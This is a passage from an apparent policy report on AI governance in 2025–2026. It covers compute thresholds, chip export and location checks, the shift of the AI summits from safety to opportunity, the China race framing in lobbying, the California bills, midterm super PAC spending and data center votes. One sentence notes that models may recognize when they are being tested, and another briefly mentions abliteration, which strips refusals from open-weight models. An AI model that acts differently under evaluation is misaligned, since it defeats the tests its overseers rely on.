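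The delay may be shorter than the table suggests. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a single consumer chip are a year or less behind the frontier. Distillation and public benchmarks, which tend to overstate open models' abilities, probably explain part of this.

To keep covering the same capabilities, lawmakers would have to cut the compute threshold by two thirds every year. The European threshold would fall to 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP after two years and would soon cover university laboratories. But to regulate only the few most advanced developers, lawmakers would have to raise the threshold, because everyone's training runs are growing, so a single threshold cannot serve both goals. A compute threshold works better as an easy way to decide which models to examine first than as a test of which ones are dangerous.

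In September, Amodei suggested slowing AI either by limiting the compute that companies use to improve their models or by blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards. Parekh reports that Amodei now prefers the second option, and tells investors that a compute cap would have directly reduced demand for chips. Capability thresholds avoid the problem that rising efficiency creates for compute limits, but they bring back the problems of benchmarks, including models that recognize when they are being tested.

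### Who is using the chips, and where they are

The January 2026 rule requires Chinese companies that import chips to screen their own customers, much as banks must, and to make sure that nobody on an American blacklist gets remote access (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). ChinaTalk argues that without such checks the US government can't know how China is using compute.

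These checks could also be used for safety, because anyone training a frontier model outside a large company has to rent thousands of chips. But the current rules depend on a customer's nationality and military ties, not on what it is training. An American start-up could rent 100,000 chips for a reckless experiment without triggering the November rule, while a Chinese hospital group would need a license for a data center with more than the equivalent of 760 H100s. A safety rule would require every large customer to report the size and purpose of its training runs.

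Location verification would help against smuggling. A trusted server sends a request that only a particular chip can answer and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 km. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, would need at least about 17 milliseconds to answer a server there. However, someone who extracted the secret key that identifies the chip could answer from a different machine. A slow reply also proves little, since ordinary network traffic can cause delays.

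In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton proposed making location checks compulsory for exported AI chips. These checks would suit a government that wants to keep its lead, and they could also help enforce an agreement between rivals about where each keeps its chips. They would not have caught the companies that rented chips legally, because those chips were where they were supposed to be. The checks also cannot show whether a chip is training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

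## How summits and other governments moved from safety towards opportunity

The global AI summits are one possible venue for rivals to negotiate where each keeps its chips. The series began in 2023 with a meeting about catastrophic risk. In February 2026, the governments at the fourth summit endorsed a declaration that does not contain the word "safety" or "risk".

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

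Britain hosted the first summit, at Bletchley Park, to work out next steps for developing frontier AI safely, according to the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional." They resolved to study these risks together, while leaving each country free to regulate in its own way. The declaration uses the word "safety" 12 times but also endorses "pro-innovation" regulation and help for developing countries.

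A smaller group of leaders met in Seoul in May 2024. Digital Watch's *Seoul declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) includes an annex on cooperation in safety science. According to TVC News, governments and companies agreed at the time that the next summit, in Paris, would define red lines, or levels of risk that would require an international response.

They defined none in Paris. One passage of the final text, Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, lists "safe" among six qualities that AI should have. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) reports that 58 countries signed, but The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) puts the total at 61.

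| Summit | Who endorsed the text | Main commitments | Place of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Study frontier risks together and write policies to match | The main subject |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU, without China | Cooperate on safety science | One of three aims, with innovation and inclusion |
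| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | About 60 signatories, including China but not the United States or Britain | Promote open models and narrow inequalities | One desirable quality among several |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries and two organizations, including the United States, Britain and China | Share tools, skills and research voluntarily | The word does not appear, though "security" does |

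The United States and Britain gave nearly opposite reasons for refusing to sign the Paris summit agreement. Vice President Vance told delegates that over-regulation could hold the industry back, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. The British government objected that the agreement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and said too little about national security. Britain's explanation is hard to accept entirely, because a year later the government endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which is no clearer on either subject.

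The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Its section on secure AI favors "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation. According to Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026), critics thought the declaration too generic to protect the public. It's easy to see why the Americans came back, since the declaration places no obligations on them.

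The summits may have changed focus because they grew. Most of the countries that joined later don't build frontier models, so they have more reason to ask how they will get access to these models. But the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, made the same shift without adding any members. In 2023 its code of conduct recommended testing models for biological threats and for the ability to copy themselves. Kraus (2025) points out in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that the word "safety" does not appear in the group's 2025 statement on AI and prosperity.

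Kraus attributes much, but not all, of this to the Trump administration. France had proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, but in late 2023, before Donald Trump returned to office, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. In between, the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million, which gave France an AI company to protect. One of the company's co-founders, a former minister under President Macron, warned that the cost of complying "could kill Mistral."

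### Safety institutes without "safety"

Britain and the United States had both set up AI safety institutes in 2023. Soon after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). Months later the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The international network that links such institutes has since dropped "safety" from its name too, and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

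In Britain, the institute's remit narrowed when its name changed. The institute said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech," although in 2023 it had promised to study bias and misinformation. It has kept working on severe risks, including hacking and AI systems that are hard to monitor. The change was therefore a bigger loss for people worried about discrimination than for those worried about losing control of AI.

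The American institute's purpose changed more than its testing. It gained the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments," which is unrelated to whether a model is dangerous. Its staff still check whether models resist jailbreaking and hijacking, as a safety institute would. But several of its most prominent reports compare Chinese models with American ones, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick used one of them to argue against relying on foreign AI. The two institutes still assess some models together.

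### Competitiveness in Europe

At the Paris summit, Macron promised that Europe would "simplify" its rules and said "we have to resynchronize with the rest of the world." Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced €50 billion of public money for AI infrastructure. Companies promised another €150 billion over five years, according to DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025).

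The Commission also withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability, which was separate from the EU's new product liability rules. In November 2025 it proposed reducing paperwork for smaller companies and delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, by up to 16 months. It kept most duties for the largest general-purpose models, including duties that depend on a compute threshold, so the delay mostly affects protection against present harms rather than catastrophes.

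European leaders borrow the language of a race, but they fear slow growth and dependence on foreign companies more than domination by a rival. Their remedy, simpler rules, doesn't fit that problem very well. Europe was already behind in frontier AI before the AI Act became law in 2024, so the Act can't be the original cause of the gap. Simpler rules might help European companies catch up, but would not give them the capital and chips that American companies have.

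*AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank on European regulation, recommends that the EU stop trying to imitate either superpower. It argues that governments can influence AI either by controlling companies directly or by using competition law to keep a few of them from becoming too powerful. It says the EU should rely less on direct control and more on competition law, and should work with middle powers such as Canada, Japan and Britain. For these countries, AI matters more as something every industry can use than as a geopolitical prize. Amazon and Microsoft, which supported the project, would gain from lighter regulation but lose from tougher competition law.

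### Access for India, sovereignty for everyone

India co-chaired the Paris summit and hosted the next one, the first in the Global South, as Nolan (2026) notes in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. In India's framing, the problem is that most countries can't afford AI or adapt it to their needs, and the remedies are cheaper access, open-source applications and training for workers.

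Accelerationists also want AI to spread quickly, but they expect markets to do it. India wants governments to cooperate so that poorer countries aren't left out. The New Delhi declaration doesn't say who would pay for this. In it, countries only "take note of" a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI.

Access and safety overlap more than the declaration suggests. A brief from the United Nations' scientific panel on AI found that models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. The panel recommends that countries test models in their own languages, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). A government that wants to use AI in its hospitals needs these tests even if it has no interest in catastrophic risk.

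Many governments outside the United States and China now want their own computing power and describe this as sovereignty. Canada has a C$2 billion Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, and Britain plans to expand its public research computing at least twentyfold by 2030. Yoshua Bengio, who led the international safety review, helped write a proposal for mid-sized economies to pool their efforts. The Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025) quotes a prediction that countries that can neither build leading models nor get the hardware to train them will have to choose between "dependence and weakness."

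The figures show why Bengio and his co-authors want to pool resources. Epoch AI estimates that all countries other than the United States and China together have about 18% of the world's AI compute. If all of Europe's €200 billion arrived over five years, it would be €40 billion a year, or about 5–7% of what the United States is probably spending in 2026.

Owning a data center also doesn't end a country's dependence on the United States, because most of the chips are American designs and Washington can change its export rules at short notice, as it did in November 2026 for Malaysia, Brazil and others. Barbados' prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants a more modest kind of sovereignty. She would make it a condition of sale that a government can cut off a foreign model in an emergency, which a small country could write into a contract without owning any chips.

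These plans differ in their effects on safety. In the precipice model of an AI race, extra competitors usually make disaster more likely, so a dozen national attempts to build frontier models would be worse than one joint project. A national data center that runs existing models for schools and hospitals does not add a competitor to the race.

### The same priorities, or only the same words

Researchers at the University of Cambridge examined whether rivalry between the United States and China was splitting the rest of the world's AI policy. They analyzed 1,041 policy documents, spanning a decade, from nine international bodies, including the United Nations, NATO, the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

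*Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) reports that the bodies had arrived at similar priorities, though the researchers had expected fragmentation. These priorities included accountable algorithms, data protection, help for workers, security cooperation, and uses of AI in health and climate policy. The bodies differed mainly in method. To make AI decisions transparent, for example, APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, relies on officials to authorize a system before anyone uses it. ASEAN requires that people know when AI affects a decision about them. The African Union wants explanations that make sense in local cultures.

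Turbov calls such methods functionally equivalent because each lets people examine, challenge and correct a decision. He concludes that countries can cooperate without adopting the same rules and suggests starting with practical problems such as pandemics and farming.

Turbov's finding is useful, but he reads too much into it. He argues that the bodies converged because they faced the same challenges, and that this makes the convergence durable. But some of the agreement is probably copying, since many of the bodies share members and, as he describes, the G20, a group of major economies, endorsed principles that the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, had written in 2019. His list of priorities also omits loss of control, the subject on which cooperation between the two leading countries matters most.

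Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, are much less optimistic. They studied official texts from the EU, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025 to see which words appear near "safety," or near 安全 in Chinese. For each pair of words, they counted how often both fell within the same stretch of 15 words and calculated

NPMI = ln[*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) × *p*(*y*))] / −ln *p*(*x*, *y*)

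where *p*(*x*) is the share of stretches that contain word *x*, and *p*(*x*, *y*) the share that contain both. The score is 0 if the words meet only as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they always appear together.

| Texts | Words most closely tied to safety | Most influential terms for putting policy into practice |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Health (0.52), security (0.32) | Certification, documents and quality checks |
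| United States | Robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | Education, employment and finance |
| China | Stability (0.24), testing (0.23) | AI-generated content and its labels |

Guo and Zhang conclude that European, American and Chinese officials are regulating different things under the same name. In their account, European officials certify a product, American officials manage a system's performance, and Chinese officials protect social order. If they are right, governments could all sign a promise of "safe AI" without agreeing on what would violate it.

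The differences may be smaller than they appear. In the Chinese texts, stability scores barely higher than testing, and part of the contrast comes from the double meaning of 安全 (safety or security). The American texts include an executive order by President Biden that Trump revoked in January 2025. The analysis covers what governments write, not how they enforce it.

The two studies are compatible, because governments can share general goals and still disagree about what counts as meeting them. This gives diplomats a reason to negotiate over specific events and tests instead of the word "safety." Governments can more easily agree that a company must report an AI agent that breaks into somebody else's computers than agree on what makes an agent safe.

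### Paris again, then Bridgetown

After the July attack on Hugging Face and the incidents that followed, some governments turned their attention back to safety. On November 9, 2026, Macron hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of whom joined by video, and launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Less than two years earlier, his summit in the same city had shifted its focus towards investment.

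Six countries and ten companies initially signed the declaration, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The countries were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. By November 23, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

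Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign the Paris Call, and neither did China, Google or Meta (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

The signatories made three main promises:

- They will develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publish the findings that are not sensitive.
- Developers will disclose their models' abilities and known risks, support independent evaluation, and build ways to shut models down.
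- Governments, companies and researchers will share warnings about serious incidents, and governments will give whistleblowers confidential channels.

The promise about shutdowns explicitly covers training and internal use. This improves on rules that apply only once a company releases a model and so would not have covered the July attack. Developers also acknowledge the danger of "abliteration," a technique for removing refusals from an open-weight model.

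The promise about outside evaluation is weaker. Developers will support it only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk," and in line with existing practices, so a company could sign without changing anything. The text also sets no common limit on risk and no deadline. The French safety group CeSIA says it lacks enforcement power. The wording also varies between official websites. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version list verification among the most urgent needs, but the Canadian version leaves it out.

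UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants a form of AI governance that every country could join. In July the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, where he named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as his priorities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). The participants included 111 countries that had never before joined a discussion on AI.

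On November 23 he and Mottley held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. Guterres called on governments to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks. It would include common safety measures and testing methods, basic transparency, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that can't afford to carry this out.

The summit also called for more investment in AI in the Global South. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants proposed regional pools of chips that countries could share. The Bridgetown summit thus combined the safety agenda of Bletchley Park with the concern for access raised in New Delhi.

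The next day Guterres made his case to the Security Council. He argued that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He repeated his demand for a binding agreement on autonomous weapons and said only people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

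The framework is only an invitation to start talks and imposes no requirements yet. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and his successor will inherit the deadline. If the United States and China do not join, the framework would mostly bind countries that have no frontier models.

Those countries do have customers, and Macron wants companies to accept the Paris principles before they can sell in a market. This would apply Mottley's condition of sale on a larger scale. A developer could ignore Barbados, but probably not the whole EU. Europe would risk American tariffs, however, because most of the leading developers are American. Kraus recounts that Trump signed an order in February 2025 threatening tariffs on countries whose measures discriminate against American companies.

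## What the framings do to laws, elections and public opinion

For years, American AI companies have argued against rules at home and abroad by pointing to China. It is hard to tell whether the argument works, because a bill may fail for reasons unrelated to the campaign against it, and a political committee may back a candidate who would have won anyway.

### An argument for almost anything

When senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 about the misuse of Facebook users' data, he told them that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Transformer traces later uses of this argument. In 2024 Andreessen's firm paid for a website which warned that a California safety bill, SB 1047, would "let China take the lead on AI." In 2025 the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran Facebook and television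 ads about the AI race. Its chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would slow American innovation and give China an opening. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* describes the role of Targeted Victory, a Republican firm, in the campaign against that patchwork.

Companies also cite China when they lobby the government. OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times and invoke it in every proposal. OpenAI gives beating China as the reason to build data centers faster, put more AI in government offices and relax copyright limits on training data. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. The Pentagon's yearly budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts.

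That sequence doesn't prove that the lobbying worked. ChatGPT was released during the same period, and generals can learn about drones in Ukraine on their own. But people who work in Washington think the argument is effective. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer.

Anthropic invokes China to argue for limits on chip sales, while Nvidia invokes it to argue against them. The Biden administration took the first view, and the Trump administration has leaned towards the second. If the same framing can justify both policies, it can't be what decides between them. It probably helps whichever companies already have officials' attention. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder is a foundation that works on catastrophic risks, so Transformer has a stake in this debate too.

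### Mutually assured deregulation

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri gives the most developed account of how talk of a race affects regulation. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the underlying idea the "Regulation Sacrifice": the belief that each month of extra speed adds more to national security than any oversight could. He doesn't ask whether the race is real. He asks whether deregulation would help a country win it, which requires three assumptions:

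1. Moving faster produces a lead that lasts.
2. Regulation slows innovation by a lot.
3. Going ahead without safeguards makes the country safer.

Abiri rejects all three. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Companies report that well-designed rules make development smoother, and research on environmental regulation has generally found small effects on competitiveness. As for safety, he expects deregulation to help attackers first with hacking and disinformation, then with biological weapons, and finally to produce systems that nobody can control. If every government drops its safeguards to keep up with the others, they all become more exposed.

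His answer to the first assumption is the best of the three, although it relies on benchmark scores that probably overstate the follower's abilities. Even a six-month lead is short, but a supporter of racing could reply that a country has to keep racing because its lead is short. His answer to the second assumption is weaker because carmakers had years to adapt to emissions rules, while AI developers lead one another by months.

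Abiri also argues that the race narrative limits how much governments are willing to regulate. The record is mixed. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, California passed a law for frontier developers in September 2025, and New York passed the RAISE Act that December, all while politicians and companies were constantly talking about China. But Congress had passed no comprehensive AI safety law by the 2026 midterms, the EU has proposed delaying parts of its Act, and both state laws mostly require companies to disclose information. This fits a modest version of Abiri's claim, that the China argument weakens laws without preventing them. It also fits ordinary legislative compromise, which produces mild laws on subjects unrelated to China too.

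### Two California bills

California offers the closest thing to a comparison, because State Senator Scott Wiener wrote two bills there on the same subject. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, in September 2025.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models that use more than 10^26 FLOP and cost over $100 million to train | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year |
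| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or comparable disasters | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it |
| Outside audits | Every year | Not required |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

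Supporters defended SB 1047 mainly as a way to prevent catastrophes. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in the field, backed it on those grounds. OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Newsom's stated reasons for his veto had little to do with China. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something risky, and that it could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models caused harm. He agreed with Wiener that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. These may not have been his real reasons, as he also had a large industry in his state to consider.

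After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their report recommended an approach it summed up as "trust but verify." SB 53 closely followed the report's recommendations. Wiener and Newsom presented the new bill as a transparency measure, and when Newsom signed it, he said California could protect the public while its AI industry continued to thrive. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed.

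Both the language and the duties changed between the safety-framed bill that failed in 2024 and SB 53, which passed in 2025 with a friendlier framing. SB 53 dropped the audits and the duty of care, the parts companies disliked most. A bill that requires less usually meets less resistance, however its author describes it, so comparing these two bills can't show whether the language mattered. That would take a strict bill presented as a transparency measure, or a mild one presented as catastrophe prevention.

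### The fight over state laws

Because Congress had not regulated frontier models, the industry mainly targeted the states. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have preempted, or overridden, state law by stopping states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. The bill set no federal rules in its place. Abiri recounts that advocates of the measure warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China.

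On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition, and so overstates the defeat of the China argument. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, had negotiated a shorter, five-year version with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. She withdrew her support, the compromise collapsed, and Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium. The House vote is just as hard to interpret, because members were voting on an enormous tax and spending bill in which AI was a minor item.

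The opponents' arguments are more informative than either count. Blackburn worried about children online and about musicians whose voices AI can imitate. Republican governors objected that Washington was taking away their states' powers. Few opponents disputed that China was a rival, but they thought other things mattered more, and a framing based only on that rivalry did not address their concerns.

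After Congress declined to add preemption of state AI laws to a defense bill, President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025. It created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept them. It also asked for a draft federal law. "We have to be unified. China is unified," Trump said at the signing, adding that China has "one vote," President Xi's (quoted in the blog The Greek Courier, 2026). Trump was using one-man rule as an example to follow, although American politicians more often cite it as a reason to beat China.

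An executive order can't override a state law; only Congress or a court can. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump signed his order. The federal government also had little to offer in place of state laws beyond the officially voluntary testing framework that an executive order created in June 2026. By November 2026, supporters of preemption were still asking for a federal law and had spent a lot of money trying to elect people who would vote for one.

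### What the political committees spent

A super PAC is a committee that can spend unlimited sums on an election as long as it doesn't coordinate with the candidates. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, sorts those that focused on AI into camps:

| Camp | Main committees | Who pays | What they want | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | Leading the Future and its affiliates | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman ($25 million together) | Light regulation and one national law | $27.9 million |
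| Safety | Public First and its affiliates | Anthropic, Amodei and other AI researchers, among others | Binding rules for frontier developers | $44.4 million, including the populists |
| Populists | Guardrails Alliance, Tomorrow Together | Tech workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | To make AI money a liability for politicians | Included above |

The groups that wanted more regulation therefore outspent the ones that wanted less, although most people had expected the opposite when Leading the Future announced a fund of about $100 million. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) uses a different tracker, which puts the total at $79 million across 68 races. The totals differ because the trackers count different committees. Anthropic also gave $40 million to a nonprofit associated with Public First. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports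 that it did so on the condition that the money wasn't used on elections.

Most of the spending came in the primaries, where Sledge counts $50.7 million from the two big networks. Of that, $21.3 million was spent for or against a single candidate, Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and estimates of what Public First and its allies spent to support him range from $15 million to $19 million.

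Bores narrowly lost to Micah Lasher. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Lasher had co-sponsored the same law, supported a moratorium on data centers, and promised to pursue Bores's agenda. Leading the Future had therefore failed to keep an advocate of AI regulation out of the seat, although Public First's candidate lost. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for regulation, said Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks made him famous. A news article reposted by Encode AI quotes someone familiar with Leading the Future's strategy who thought the group was unlikely to run a campaign like that again.

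### What the advertisements talked about

Leading the Future's donors believe in acceleration, and the committee's stated purpose includes opposing policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority." Its advertising gave voters little sign of either idea. In the Illinois primaries in March, according to Fortune (2026), the AI and cryptocurrency committees only occasionally alluded to their industries. They promised that their candidates would fight Trump and support liberal policies. Semafor's *The year tech started losing* found no techno-optimism in any of the campaigns.

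One exception was in Kansas, where a conservative group called Alliance for a Better Future ran an advertisement that praised AI and warned that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit" (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). The candidate it supported, Senator Roger Marshall, lost.

Opponents of the industry campaigned much more openly. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes an analysis that found Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress or governor aired advertisements against technology companies or data centers.

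Campaigns usually test their messages before broadcasting them, so if warnings about China or promises of abundance won votes, a committee with tens of millions of dollars would presumably have found out and used them. This indirect evidence suggests that the rivalry framing is mainly an argument for officials, who can be held responsible if a rival gets ahead, and that voters had other concerns.

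### How the candidates did

In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. Its biggest effort in a close race was in South Carolina, where committees linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent.

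Gage writes that Leading the Future lost every competitive general election it entered. That is slightly unfair, because it also backed Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat who won by five points. His race is the most instructive of the year because the two networks took opposite sides. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent about $260,000 for Moskowitz, less than a third of the roughly $857,000 that Public First's Republican arm spent for his opponent, Scott Singer.

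Party is the easiest explanation for these results. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and Public First's Democrats won while nearly all its Republicans lost. Apart from Wiener, who wrote the two California bills and won a seat in San Francisco, the candidates Gage lists for the two networks ran in 11 closely watched races. Democrats won ten, and the eleventh was the Nebraska Senate race, where the Republican, Pete Ricketts, faced an independent. All of these results could have been predicted from the candidates' parties, without knowing who paid for the advertisements.

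The same caution applies to the populists' record of 11 wins in 11 attempts. Those wins were defeats of only ten people, because both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a very bad year for their party. Only Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat in Los Angeles, lost without a national wave against his party. Gage, whose institute is aligned with the Democrats, gives the same warning about the wave.

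A committee can also produce an impressive record by choosing easy races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that served as a model for the AI committees. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92%. It had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, and 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," although most of the Republicans it backed had lost. Leading the Future said it was committed for several elections and that "2028 will show who actually cares." Guardrails Alliance said its goal was to make AI money "politically toxic." OpenAI's president was one of the largest donors, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

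The spending may still have influenced legislators in ways that election results don't show. A member of Congress in a safe seat who received a contribution has a reason to take the donor's calls, and one who saw $8 million spent against Bores has a reason to avoid writing an AI bill. If these effects exist, they would appear in votes and bills over the next two years.

### Data centers on the ballot

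The clearest votes were on data centers. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that on November 3, voters went against the industry on 40 of 41 local ballot measures in ten states. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four Ohio towns banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others banned data centers altogether.

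Voters worried about water, electricity, noise and land, and in Texas about tax breaks. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites a projected cost of nearly $3.3 billion for the state's sales tax exemption, which the new Texas senator, James Talarico, wants to end. These complaints don't belong to any of the five framings. The closest is the version of safety that starts from harms people already suffer, but complaints such as noise apply whether or not the AI models are dangerous.

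The measures may nevertheless slow AI more than any safety law has. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of planned growth in American data center capacity. Not all of those moratoria will happen, and companies can build elsewhere. Moving a data center from Ohio to another state or to the Gulf does not make it safer. People who want to slow AI for safety reasons have gained allies who would be satisfied with quieter data centers and lower electricity bills.

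The figure of 40 out of 41 also overstates how unpopular data centers are nationally, because measures reach the ballot where people have already organized against a project. Surveys also find that data centers are unpopular, but less so.

### What the polls can show

In a September 2026 CNN poll, more than 75% of Americans had fears or concerns about the growth of AI, and seven in ten opposed data centers in their communities (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). In October, a Bowling Green State University poll found that 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on building new data centers. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote.

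Hashim disputes the impression the exit poll gives, arguing that this was not "the AI election" and that AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. He and the poll could both be right, because a voter who always votes for Democrats can sincerely call data centers a major factor without having considered voting for anyone else. The poll's question also doesn't show which way the issue pushed people, though the ballot measures leave little doubt.

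None of these figures shows how a framing affects opinion. To measure that, researchers would have to show randomly assigned groups the same policy with different justifications. One group might read that compulsory testing prevents disasters, another that it would let China catch up, and a third no justification. Any difference in support would then come from the wording. Kahneman and Tversky's disease experiment produced a difference of 50 percentage points, large enough to detect with a few dozen participants. If mentioning China changed support by five points, an experiment would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. In real campaigns, however, people hear both sides, and competing messages may cancel out.

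The evidence that framings change public opinion on AI is thin. Polls suggest that most Americans were uneasy about AI in 2026 despite years of warnings about China, so the rivalry framing had not made most of them enthusiastic. But nobody knows how uneasy they would have been without it.

### The companies' own warnings in court

On November 12, 2026, nine days after the election, several nonprofits, including Public Citizen, filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

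Warnings about AI's dangers are an unusual case of a framing with direct legal consequences. When an executive tells Congress that AI could be catastrophic, the statement supports a request for regulation, but plaintiffs can also cite it in a complaint as evidence that the company knew about the danger and carried on. The companies can answer that they were describing what future systems might do, and that they warned people in order to reduce the risk.

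The plaintiffs' harder problem is that California generally requires private parties who sue over unfair competition to show that they have already lost money or property. Extinction has not happened, so nobody has lost anything to it yet. Judges may also be reluctant to use a consumer protection law to decide a question that Congress has avoided for years.

The suit could affect what companies say even if it fails. Lawyers who read it will probably advise executives to talk less about extinction, and the companies that have warned the public most openly have the most to lose from those warnings. Outsiders would then know less about what the people building these systems fear.

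## Safety checks under a US policy of winning

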